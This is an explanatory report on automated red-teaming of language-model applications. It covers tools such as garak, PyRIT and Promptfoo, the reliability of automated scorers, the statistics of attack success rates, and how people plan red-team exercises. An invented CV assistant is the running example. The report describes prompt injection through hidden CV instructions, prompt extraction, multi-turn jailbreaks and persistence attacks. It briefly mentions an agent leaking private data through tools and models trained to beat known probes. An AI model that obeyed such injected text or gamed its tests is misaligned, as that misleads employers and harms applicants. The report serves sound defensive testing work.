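The software can also compare the target's pass rate with the average and spread across a set of recent models. garak's *Calibration* presents this as a way to tell whether a score is good, but it is only a partial answer. If most models fail a probe 60 per cent of the time, a target that fails 45 per cent of the time will look strong, even though an attacker would succeed on nearly half of attempts. A comparison with general-purpose models also has limited value for an application that only summarises CVs.

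*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes how Promptfoo users list the test cases and the systems to test in a configuration file written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. Promptfoo then sends the prompts. A development team can keep this file with the application's code and run the same tests before each release. If someone rewrites the CV assistant's instructions and an old problem returns, the team can find it before customers do. However, developers may fix the application's responses to the listed prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, so the list needs new prompts from time to time.

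These differences are matters of emphasis. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, PyRIT can also run automatically in a release process. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, examined Promptfoo 0.122.0 in August and found that it can also check which tools an AI agent used, with what inputs and in what order. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* argues that all three tools still take too much setup. It presents an agent from the security company Dreadnode that builds and runs a test from the tester's plain-language description of the objective. This saves labour, but the tester still has to think of the right objective.

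Two government-backed projects overlap with these tools. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is mainly a framework for evaluations. It can give the target tools and a task inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Arora and colleagues report that version 0.3.260 has more than 200 academic benchmarks but only partial support for red-teaming. Singapore's Project Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks and red-teaming in one program, and testers can attack an application by hand or with automated prompts.

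### Who owns the tools

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo gave a leading model developer control of a tool that many companies use to test models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI (2026) announced the agreement on 9 March, subject to the usual closing conditions. Webster and D'Angelo, who founded Promptfoo in 2024, said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that it had 130,000 monthly active users. They promised to keep the tool open source and keep supporting models from many providers.

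Open code offers real protection because anyone can read the probes and scorers, and outsiders could copy the project and continue it themselves if the maintainers neglected rival models. But the owner pays the people who decide which probes to write next, which models to support first and which scorer to recommend. Those decisions could favour OpenAI's models even if nobody falsified a result. The founders also want to build their technology into OpenAI's models and infrastructure. If OpenAI trained its models to resist Promptfoo's probes, the models would do well on those probes whether or not they had become safer in general.

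OpenAI also plans to include Promptfoo's testing and record-keeping in Frontier, its platform for building AI agents. A customer could then buy an agent, its testing and the compliance records from the same company. This is efficient, and regular testing by a company with a stake in the results is better than no testing, but a regulator or a rejected applicant would have good reason to want an independent assessment as well.

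None of the large companies that own these toolkits is neutral. Microsoft sells AI products and used PyRIT to build the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for AI developers (Microsoft, 2025). NVIDIA sells its own models and the chips that most AI companies depend on. In two sample reports in Microsoft's guide to PyRIT, both the target and the scorer are OpenAI models, and in one report GPT-4o scores its own responses. The recruitment company can easily avoid this by choosing a scorer from a different developer than the target, and by repeating an important test with a second toolkit.

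### A run on the CV assistant

Most of garak's probes are a poor fit for the CV assistant. Nobody is likely to ask it for malware, and whether it invents names of software packages matters little to an employer. Suppose the company picks four families of probes:

- instructions to the model hidden in a CV
- attempts to extract the company's own instructions to the assistant
- attempts to produce offensive text about an applicant
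- attempts to get web code into the summary, which the recruiter's browser might then run

The team has to place the probes inside realistic CVs and job descriptions. Uploading a bare prompt in place of a CV mainly tests how the assistant handles a broken file.

The team has 100 prompts, 25 in each family. It sends each prompt in four versions: unchanged, translated into Spanish, paraphrased and encoded. It then repeats every version five times.

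100 prompts × 4 versions × 5 repeats = 2,000 calls to the assistant

If each call takes ten seconds, the run takes about five and a half hours with one call at a time, or less than an hour and a half with four at once, which is PyRIT's default limit for a scenario. Using a language model as the scorer adds another 2,000 calls. Multi-turn tests need more calls. With 100 objectives, five repeats and up to five turns per conversation, the assistant receives up to 2,500 messages. The attacking model writes each message and the scorer judges each reply, so the total can reach 7,500 calls.

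Invented results for the single-turn run might look like this:

| Probe family | Failed responses | Attack success rate | Inputs that failed at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a CV | 60 of 500 | 12% | 30 of 100 |
| Extracting the company's instructions | 10 of 500 | 2% | 2 of 100 |
| Offensive text | 0 of 500 | 0% | 0 of 100 |
| Web code in the summary | 5 of 500 | 1% | 5 of 100 |
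| All | 75 of 2,000 | 3.75% | 37 of 400 |

The overall success rate in the bottom line is the least informative figure, because a single rate for a product largely reflects the mix of probes. If the team had left out the probes for offensive text, the rate would have risen to 5 per cent with no change in the assistant, and adding another 500 easy prompts would have lowered it to 3 per cent.

The main problem is in the first row. An applicant who hides an instruction in her CV succeeds 12 per cent of the time on average, but 30 of the 100 inputs worked at least once in five tries, so her odds are much better if she can resubmit. Suppose the breakdown by version shows that 35 of the 60 failures came from the 125 responses to Spanish text (a failure rate of 28 per cent) and only five from the 125 responses to the unchanged prompts (4 per cent). The developers would know to start with how the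 assistant handles CVs in other languages, and the stored record would give them 35 examples.

The results for the bottom two probe families need checking before anyone acts on them. In the first of Microsoft's sample reports, the scorer's accuracy is about 88 per cent. A scorer that is wrong about one time in eight could easily have produced all five apparent failures with web code, or missed some offensive summaries. According to the other sample report, nobody has yet evaluated that configuration of the scorer. A person should read the five responses, which takes a few minutes. Checking the 500 supposedly clean ones takes longer, but a random sample of 50 would be a sensible start.

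### What the tools miss

The worst faults of a CV assistant may look ordinary. It could leave out a qualification, mark an applicant down for time spent raising children, or invent a dismissal from a previous job. Standard probes mainly test for weaknesses that many systems share, so they would probably miss these faults. Because acceptable behaviour depends on context, garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* lets users select the behaviours that matter in their setting. But someone at the recruitment company still has to realise that the assistant might penalise career breaks.

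Standard scorers can fit just as badly. The scorer in Microsoft's sample reports counts any reply other than a refusal as a success for the attacker. That makes sense when every prompt asks for something harmful, but the CV assistant is supposed to answer. If it ignored a hidden instruction and wrote an accurate summary, this scorer would still count the attack as a success. A filter for offensive content would miss a successful attack, since a polite recommendation to interview an unqualified applicant contains nothing offensive. The team needs its own scorer that compares the recommendation with the one the assistant gives for the same CV without the hidden instruction.

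Automated tests also cover very little time. A multi-turn attack may last five messages, while a recruiter may use the assistant every day for a year. During that year, the developer may update the underlying model, and the store of CVs will grow. Repeating the test before each release can show the effect of an update, but not whether recruiters still read the summaries.

The gap is wider for agents, which act as well as write. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that replies politely while sending private data through one of its tools. A scorer that checks only the reply would pass it. If the recruitment company let its assistant email applicants, the company would have to check those emails as well as the summaries.

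*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) examines how well PyRIT can test agentic systems. In one scenario, the tester briefly gives an agent a more powerful role, withdraws it, and checks whether the agent still tries to use the extra powers. PyRIT can send the messages and record the answers, but it has no built-in model of an agent's permissions, memory or tools, so the roles exist only in the text of the conversation. Such a test can show that the model would try to open a restricted file, but not whether the file system would stop it. A company needs to know both, and the second is arguably more important because access controls work even when the model has been fooled.

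Some of the assessment applies to an older version of PyRIT. The testers used a database and component names that no longer appear in Microsoft's current documentation, and their complaint that PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns seems inconsistent with its ten built-in scenarios and their data sets. Their criticism about agents is better supported. Arora and colleagues checked the documentation for version 1.1.0 in October 2026 and found no measure of tool use and no way to verify what an agent had changed. They were promoting their own evaluation tool, but they acknowledge that a feature missing in their comparison might still be possible to build from other features. This would explain why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says PyRIT can score tool calls, since a programmer can write such a scorer. Inspect is the more natural starting point for a team that wants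 to check the final state of a mailbox or database, because Arora and colleagues found that it supports such checks.

Most questions of fairness also fall outside a standard run. garak can detect slurs, and PyRIT's default data sets include fairness prompts, but the scorer normally judges one response at a time, so it may miss unequal treatment. The assistant could write 2,000 courteous summaries, pass every check for offensive language, and still recommend interviews for men twice as often as for equally qualified women. To detect this, the team has to send counterfactual pairs and compare the results by group, as fairness libraries such as LangFair do. PyRIT could send the pairs and store the responses, but its standard report breaks down success rates by attack strategy, not by the applicant's sex or race.

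## How automated scoring decides that a test has failed

A red-teaming tool calculates the attack success rate by counting the scorer's decisions. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, therefore write the scorer into the formula:

ASR(S) = (1/N) × Σ S(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is one of N prompts, M(xᵢ) is the target's response to it, and S is the scorer, which returns 1 if it classifies the response as a failure and 0 otherwise. Changing S can therefore change the rate even if the prompts and responses stay the same.

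The rate also depends on how testers count repeated attempts. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89 per cent for their own attack and 31 per cent for a rival. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that their attack could draw on 392 responses to each prompt, while the rival got one. A prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures could not show which attack was better. In the paper's experiment with an older Llama model, 83 per cent of plain requests produced at least one apparent success when sent 50 times each. Some of those requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were hardly harmful.

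### Keyword rules, classifiers, language models and people

The simplest scorers look for particular words. Song (2026) reports in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT initially searched replies for a password, or for "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. The password check is reliable because the password either appears or it doesn't. The refusal check is much less reliable, since a model can refuse without apologising, or apologise and then comply. Mu (2026) adds in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply may contain no refusal and still give the attacker nothing useful.

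A trained classifier is a model that has learned one sorting task from labelled examples. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, uses a classifier built from a Llama 2 model to detect whether a response shows a particular harmful behaviour. Fairness testers use similar classifiers to look for stereotypes. Classifiers need little compute to run, but they can misclassify responses that differ from their training examples.

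A language-model judge is usually a general-purpose model with written instructions, called a rubric, for grading responses. It can recognise a refusal even when the wording is unfamiliar. But Song's colleagues on Microsoft's red team found that replies that were off-topic or only sounded dangerous could trigger false alarms, while disclaimers and polite wording could cause the judge to miss harmful content.

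The wording of the judge's task affects which errors the judge makes. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares several scorers with human labels. One scorer used GPT-4o to flag anything other than a refusal. It caught 96 per cent of the attacker's real successes, but 24 per cent of the responses it flagged were false alarms. Another asked GPT-4o whether the attacker had achieved the objective. Only 11 per cent of its flags were false alarms, but it missed 30 per cent of the real successes. Two teams could use the same model as a judge and report quite different attack success rates.

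Human experts are the usual reference for checking the other scorers, and the most expensive option. Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months writing and grading several hundred examples. Human graders also disagree with each other. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), pairs of volunteers gave the same label to 85 per cent of 40 responses from one model and 79 per cent of 38 from another. RAND found that a language model with a single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, so a company gains little from human labels if the labellers don't know the subject.

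| Scorer | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Almost nothing | Misreads refusals and compliance in unexpected wording |
| Trained classifier | Cheap to run, but needs labelled training examples | Misjudges responses unlike those examples |
| Language-model judge | Often a second or two and a small fee per response | Depends on the rubric; tone, disclaimers or a fictional setting can mislead it |
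| Human expert | Skilled time for every response | Disagrees with other experts on borderline cases |

For the CV assistant, a keyword rule could detect whether a summary contains the company's confidential instructions, but not whether a hidden instruction had made the assistant too generous to an applicant.

### Changing the scorer in garak

In March 2026, Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe measured how much the choice of scorer matters in garak. They used version 0.13.2, in which 82 per cent of the built-in detectors were rule-based. They ran 25 attack categories against Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category, and repeated each scan three times, collecting about 23,000 responses.

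The researchers then scored every response twice, once with garak's default detector and once with Grok-4.1 as a language-model judge. For each category, they calculated the disagreement rate:

D = (1/N) × Σ 1{S₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ S₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

In this formula, yᵢ is the stored response, S₁ and S₂ are the two scorers, and the expression after the summation sign equals 1 when their verdicts differ and 0 when they match. Disagreement exceeded the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 22 of the 25 categories and 50 per cent in six. It ranged from 1.3 per cent in the "continuation" category to 97 per cent in the "misleading" category.

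The difference between two scorers' attack success rates can't exceed their disagreement rate, and may be much smaller. If each scorer flags ten responses out of 100 with no overlap, the disagreement rate is 20 per cent, but both report a success rate of 10 per cent. A manager comparing the success rates would see no problem, but developers would get a completely different list of responses to fix from each scorer.

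To estimate which scorer was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the responses without seeing the earlier verdicts. Across the 22 unstable categories, garak's detectors matched GPT-5.2 on 72 per cent of responses and Grok-4.1 matched it on 89 per cent. The paper calls this accuracy, but it is agreement with another language model. In the "misleading" category, garak's default detector matched GPT-5.2 on only 2 per cent of responses. The default detectors did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, including one that checks whether a model repeats text from its training data.

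A team doesn't need to replace every detector with a language-model judge. Replacing the first few, chosen for the largest gains, raised overall agreement to 81.9 per cent for an extra 15 cents per scan. Agreement peaked at 89.9 per cent after 17 replacements. Replacing all of them cost an extra $5.25 and lowered agreement slightly, to 89.3 per cent. A majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than Grok alone.

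To check GPT-5.2's labels, the paper's first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 per cent. GPT-5.2 raised ten false alarms and missed four failures. This is good evidence that its labels are usually sensible, but it comes from one person with an interest in the result, and 200 responses across 25 categories average only eight per category. Grok and GPT-5.2 may also make the same mistakes, which the study would count as correct. The improvement over keyword rules is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

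According to the paper, vulnerability scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. The researchers calculated this margin by subtracting the 67 per cent agreement between Grok and GPT-5.2 from 100 per cent. This is a worst case, because scores would move that far only if every disagreement went in the same direction, and the researchers did not observe a shift of that size. By the same method, the 59.5 per cent agreement they list for the "topic" category would give a margin of about 40 points.

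### Language-model judges on difficult responses

In a November 2026 study by Bin Safi, eight language models graded the same 900 responses with the same rubric, and the share they labelled as complying with a harmful request ranged from 1.0 to 24.8 per cent. The three lowest rates came from small models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models tended to label harmful answers written as stories or historical accounts as evasive.

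On another 900 responses, the smallest Llama judge labelled none as compliant, yet its labels matched those of the study's reference judge 78 per cent of the time, because most of the responses were refusals, which both judges identified easily. Small judges are popular because they run on a company's own computers without a fee for each response, but a company that used one could pass an unsafe product. Even without the small judges, the highest compliance rate reported by any judge was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of responses.

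The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. When Bin Safi ran the reference judge three times, its verdicts varied on 12 per cent of the first set of responses and 10 per cent of the second. The overall compliance rate moved by less than one percentage point because the changes largely cancelled out. Repeated scoring therefore matters most for small samples and for individual responses that a developer plans to investigate.

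*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a less favourable assessment of automated judges. Human labellers checked 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22 per cent, although the paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. The researchers then tested four other safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

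Judges may do better than a coin flip in an ordinary test, because the sample in *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out the responses that the first judge had passed, including most of the plain refusals that judges handle well. Mu compared six scoring methods with human labels on a data set that included refusals and found much higher accuracy. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was right 92.3 per cent of the time. HarmBench's classifier was right 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent on one group of responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

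Mu's second data set excluded refusals. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, was right on 85.5 per cent of these responses, but only 64.7 per cent of those it flagged were real successes. JADES came first again, though its developers had created one of the two data sets and may have built the same idea of success into JADES and that data set. These studies suggest that a judge's published accuracy depends heavily on how many easy cases were in the sample, so a company needs to check the judge on responses from its own tests.

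Repeated attacks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses. If an attacker tries 100 variations of a request and the target handles every one safely, the judge still has a 63 per cent chance of reporting at least one success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on many random variations seemed the most successful, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges helps less, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

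### Recovering the true rate

Even a fairly accurate scorer can greatly exaggerate how common a rare failure is. Suppose the CV assistant gives 1,000 responses, 40 of them real failures, and the scorer is right 90 per cent of the time on both failures and acceptable responses. It would flag 36 of the real failures and 96 of the acceptable responses, giving a reported failure rate of 13.2 per cent when the true rate is 4 per cent.

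- Real failures flagged: 40 × 0.9 = 36
- Acceptable responses flagged: 960 × 0.1 = 96
- Reported rate: (36 + 96) / 1,000 = 13.2 per cent

The reported rate is more than three times the true rate, and 96 of the 132 flagged responses are false alarms. The reported rate is too high because the scorer has far more acceptable responses than real failures to misjudge. If 80 per cent of responses were real failures, the same scorer would report 74 per cent and make the assistant look safer than it was.

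If the team knows how often the scorer makes each kind of error, it can work backwards. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the scorer catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. The correction is:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the CV assistant, this gives (0.132 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.032 / 0.8 = 0.04, or 4 per cent. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in both the test and the measurement of the judge's errors.

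The interval can be very wide. Suppose people label 100 real failures and 100 acceptable responses, and the scorer gets 90 of each right. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95 per cent interval of zero to about 10 per cent for the assistant's true failure rate. If people label 1,000 acceptable responses instead and the scorer gets 900 right, the interval narrows to roughly 0.6 to 7.6 per cent. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so extra labelling should go mainly to acceptable responses. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first to decide how many of each kind to add.

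The correction works badly for a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge is right 55 per cent of the time on both kinds of response, the denominator is only 0.1, so a one-percentage-point change in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

The team also has to measure the scorer's errors on responses like the ones under test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time. The judge is 80 per cent accurate on each, but it marks 46 per cent of one system's responses as failures and 60 per cent of the other's because its mix of errors differs between them. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed this problem with real models when their judges often mistook a safe kind of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one,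 which rarely happened with other models.

The correction can sometimes show that the scorer's measured error rates do not apply to the responses being tested. If the 90 per cent scorer flagged only five of 500 responses, the formula would give an impossible failure rate of about minus 11 per cent. A scorer with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate should have flagged about 50 even if the assistant had made no mistakes.

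### What zero failures can rule out

A test with no failures still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that 100 independent tests all pass is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the upper limit at the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

A product that passes all 100 tests could still fail on nearly 3 per cent of similar prompts. If it passes 1,000 tests without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 0.3 per cent.

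Repeats of one prompt are not fully independent tests. In the invented run on the CV assistant, none of the 500 responses contained offensive text. If all 500 tests were independent, the upper limit on the rate of offensive responses would be 0.6 per cent. But the tests were versions and repeats of only 25 prompts. If the versions and repeats always gave the same result as the original prompt, the company would have only 25 independent tests and the limit would be 11 per cent. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and new prompts would lower it faster than more repeats.

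These limits also assume that the scorer catches every failure. If it catches 90 per cent, the limit after 100 clean tests rises to 3.3 per cent, and if it catches one in five, to about 15 per cent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in customer-transaction agents. It argues that without independent human data, a reported failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. The 15 per cent limit relies on such data, because someone has to label responses by hand to find out what share of failures the scorer catches.

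### What to report with a score

For a score to be credible, the report should name the scorer and its exact version, including the model, the rubric and the temperature setting, which controls how much the judge's answers vary. Microsoft treats any change to these as a new scorer that needs its own accuracy figures. The report should also give the number of prompts, the repeats per prompt and the rule for combining them. Bin Safi proposes eight disclosures in all, including the number of responses in each category. Those counts require no extra work to publish, and they would have revealed the problem with the judge that never found any compliance.

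Evaluators should also report how many responses people labelled to validate the scorer, who the labellers were, and how often the scorer made each kind of error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends reporting these errors separately for each target and, where relevant, each type of attack.

For the CV assistant's test with hidden instructions, the company could report that its scorer flagged 60 of 500 responses, which came from 25 prompts, each written in four versions and run five times per version. It could add that recruiters labelled 200 other responses from the same assistant, and that the scorer caught 46 of the 50 real failures among them and passed 147 of the 150 acceptable responses. Corrected for the scorer's errors, the failure rate would be about 11 per cent. The interval around that rate would run from 7 to 15 per cent if all 500 responses were independent, but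 would probably be wider because the responses share 25 prompts.

According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner adds an interval to the attack success rate when it has at least 30 results. The interval allows for the detector's errors if somebody has measured them. Otherwise it assumes that the detector is perfect, so an interval may be narrow only because nobody has checked the detector. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* states that some detectors have not been measured and that language models supplied some of the labels used to assess the rest.

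Companies should also keep the responses themselves. The UK AI Security Institute designed Inspect so that testers can run a new scorer on saved results. If the recruitment company finds a better scorer next year, it can rescore this year's responses and see whether the assistant has improved or only the scoring has changed.

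## How people plan and run a red-team exercise

People decide which harms to look for, who should look for them and what happens to the findings, even when software sends the probes and scores the replies. Suppose the recruitment company has hired an outside red team for the three weeks before the next release of its CV assistant. The team could follow OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which came out in October and divides an exercise into eight phases. The table describes the work in each phase and gives an invented example. The descriptions draw on the July draft, as summarised by NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, so the final version may differ in detail.

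| Phase | Work | Example for the CV assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set objectives, assemble the team and agree what testers may do | Testers may upload invented CVs but may not open real ones |
| Reconnaissance | Gather information about the target's design and defences | Work out from its refusals which family of models it runs on |
| Attack surface mapping | List every point where someone can reach or influence the target | CV uploads, job descriptions, recruiters' messages |
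| Exploitation | Try attacks, grouped by the harm they aim at | Hide an instruction in a CV |
| Persistence | Check whether an attack outlasts the conversation or unlocks restricted actions | See whether one doctored CV affects later applicants |
| Impact assessment | Establish the consequences and grade their severity | Estimate how many applicants could lose an interview |
| Reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them | Write one version for engineers and one for managers |
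| Remediation | Turn confirmed attacks into monitoring rules and repeat tests | Rerun the successful probes before each release |

These phases come from computer security. They suit deliberate attacks, such as an applicant attacking the assistant, better than accidental harm, such as a recruiter receiving a demeaning summary. A team that wants to find both kinds of failure has to plan for both from the start.

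### Choosing the harm, the user and the system

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the model it uses to plan them. The system is the target, the actor is the person the testers imitate, the weakness is the flaw that lets the failure happen, and the impact is the harm that follows. The team also records the techniques it used. The same model covers attackers and ordinary users, as two invented cases show:

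| Part | A dishonest applicant | An ordinary recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete assistant | The complete assistant |
| Actor | Someone unqualified for the job | Someone with no bad intentions |
| Weakness | The model obeys text inside a CV | The model treats a career break as a lack of commitment |
| Impact | The employer interviews the wrong person | A qualified parent loses an interview |

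Choosing the actor also determines how much access the testers should have. An applicant can upload a CV but can't see the company's instructions to the model or the recruiter's screen. Testers who can see both will find more flaws, but applicants may not be able to exploit some of them. The testers should therefore report what access each finding required.

The "weakness" row is the hardest to fill in. In three of Bullwinkel and colleagues' five case studies, the entry is only insufficient or improper safety training, which gives an engineer little guidance. The other rows are more useful because they show the product team who could run into the problem and how it would harm them.

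The team also has to define failure. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. They distinguished harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, from harms considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with the first kind and 19 only with the second. A demeaning CV summary is a harm of the first kind, so the testers need written examples of acceptable and unacceptable summaries before they begin, or each will apply their own standard.

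Testers often adopt other people's definitions of harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse data sets of red-teaming prompts. Ten had reused existing data sets and generally kept the categories of harm that came with them. Participants also relied heavily on personal judgement. One favoured prompts about illegal activity because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Another, who was building a data set about social stigmas, kept the ones that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

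None of the 22 people interviewed had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, and the researchers found that participants often did not specify whom a risk would affect. Fifteen participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence of how public data sets are made than of how companies plan their tests. However, a company that starts from a public data set also adopts the choices of the people who made it.

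### Recruiting the testers

The choice of testers affects what an exercise finds, partly because some testers get far more time than others. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowd members typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while red-teaming in two of the exercises reportedly lasted six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce, which left harder problems unexplored. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both an open brief and plenty of time.

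Experts matter most when the harm is technical. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a language model can usually tell whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons of mass destruction. Their team brought in specialists for several operations because neither the red-teamers nor a model could judge how dangerous the replies were. For the CV assistant, the most useful specialist might be an experienced recruiter, who would notice if a summary left out a qualification the job required.

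Testers also need to know the language and culture of the people who will use the system. Microsoft's red team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The later stage of training was entirely in English, but the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. That may not hold for languages with less training text, and a translated prompt can still miss a local harm. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. Similarly, including a date of birth or a photograph on a CV is normal in some countries and unusual in others.

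Employees know the system well, but this can narrow their search. *Organization Matters* is based on 17 interviews in China with people who do red-teaming or work closely with it, including testers inside technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers. One said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines. Another said a manager had told them to avoid methods already described online because the engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. That is poor advice, because testers can easily rerun a known attack instead of assuming that it no longer works.

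Experts can't replace users either. In the same study, psychologists advised the developers of a therapy chatbot, but its standard psychological questionnaires often left users confused or dissatisfied. Users were also impatient with long questionnaires, so the team shortened them. Few interviewees used research on users to decide what to test. When asked whom they were protecting, interviewees gave answers that ranged from teenagers to people who believe things easily to "only consumers" of one shopping platform.

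The study can't show how common these problems are. The researchers found participants through social media and personal referrals, more than half had under a year's experience, and several of the most striking stories come from one person each. But the interviewees had less reason to present the work favourably than companies do in their own publications.

Members of the public bring perspectives that employees and experts lack, but they are usually invited late in the process. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that public events only let participants evaluate systems that companies have already built. Job applicants at such an event could report that the CV assistant had insulted them, but they would have no say in whether software should assess applicants at all.

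### Probing the assistant

During reconnaissance and mapping, the testers learn how the assistant works and trace where its information comes from. They look mainly for trust boundaries, the points where material from an outsider enters a part of the system that the company controls. The CV assistant has an obvious one, because the model reads a stranger's CV alongside the company's own instructions. The testers then compare this map with lists of known threats and decide what to try.

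Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with simple methods. Much academic research constructs attacks using calculations inside the model, which takes a lot of computing power and usually requires access that customers don't have. Microsoft's red team found that handwritten prompts often worked just as well, and real attackers also tend to use simple methods. A tester can therefore make a good start with a word processor and 20 invented CVs.

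Red-teaming lets testers follow up an odd reply, which a benchmark does not. Suppose a nurse took two years off to care for her father, and a summary of her job application calls her "less committed". Someone running a benchmark would record the score and go on to the next question, while a red-teamer would change the reason for the break, then its length, then the applicant's sex, to find out what caused the remark. Microsoft keeps the two activities separate for this reason, but once its red team understands a new harm, others can build a benchmark for it.

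Some of what companies call red-teaming is much closer to a benchmark. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four or five thousand sensitive terms on a list. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those words. Such checks may satisfy a regulator, but testers who work only from a list are unlikely to find harms it omits.

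Other harms appear only over the course of a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe tests in which red-teamers played users in distress, including people who had lost a loved one, sought mental health advice or expressed an intention to self-harm. These users are not attackers, and testers cannot identify a failure by looking for a single forbidden word. A reply could be polite and factually correct but still make the person feel worse, or keep them talking to the chatbot when they needed urgent help.

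Microsoft's red team was working with researchers and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests. Each guideline was to contain enough background to play the scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and a list of possible harms to the user, graded by severity. This design is sensible because it gives testers a shared standard without reducing the conversation to keywords. However, the paper does not report how the chatbots performed. Also, because the testers were only imitating distress, they could judge whether a reply seemed risky but not how it would affect someone in crisis.

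Few people who supply red-teaming data test whole conversations. Of the 22 participants Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 concentrated on single prompts and replies. One who studied longer exchanges explained that a model may refuse a plain request but comply when the user hides the purpose and works toward it over several messages. A recruiter could unintentionally get the same result from the CV assistant by asking a series of reasonable follow-up questions that ends with whether an applicant is likely to have children.

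To test for persistence, the red team could have the assistant summarise 50 clean CVs, upload a doctored one, and then have it summarise the same 50 in a new session. If the assistant stores notes about what an employer prefers, the doctored CV might change how it describes the other applicants. The testers would have to repeat the comparison without the doctored CV, since summaries vary from run to run.

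### AI agents as assistants to the testers

AI agents can take over much of this work, and Dreadnode already sells one that builds and runs a test from a written objective. Park, Barreto and colleagues studied what happens when agents and people share the job in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026). One agent suggested probes, a second flagged possible failures at the end of the conversation, and a third drafted the report. The human tester chose what to send, decided when to stop and made the final verdict.

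The researchers asked 71 students at an American university to find faults in a shopping assistant. Most had never done any red-teaming. Each student spent 12 minutes working with the agents and 12 minutes working alone, and about half started with each method. On average, 14.2 per cent of a student's probes succeeded with the agents' help, compared with 4.0 per cent without it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way.

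The agents' suggestions seem to have helped. The average number of attack strategies a student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. Even the probes that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when the agents were available, perhaps because the students had learned from the suggestions. The agents did much less to widen the range of harms students looked for, as the number of failure types they covered rose only from 2.4 to 2.6. Six students also said that the suggestions had steered their own thinking.

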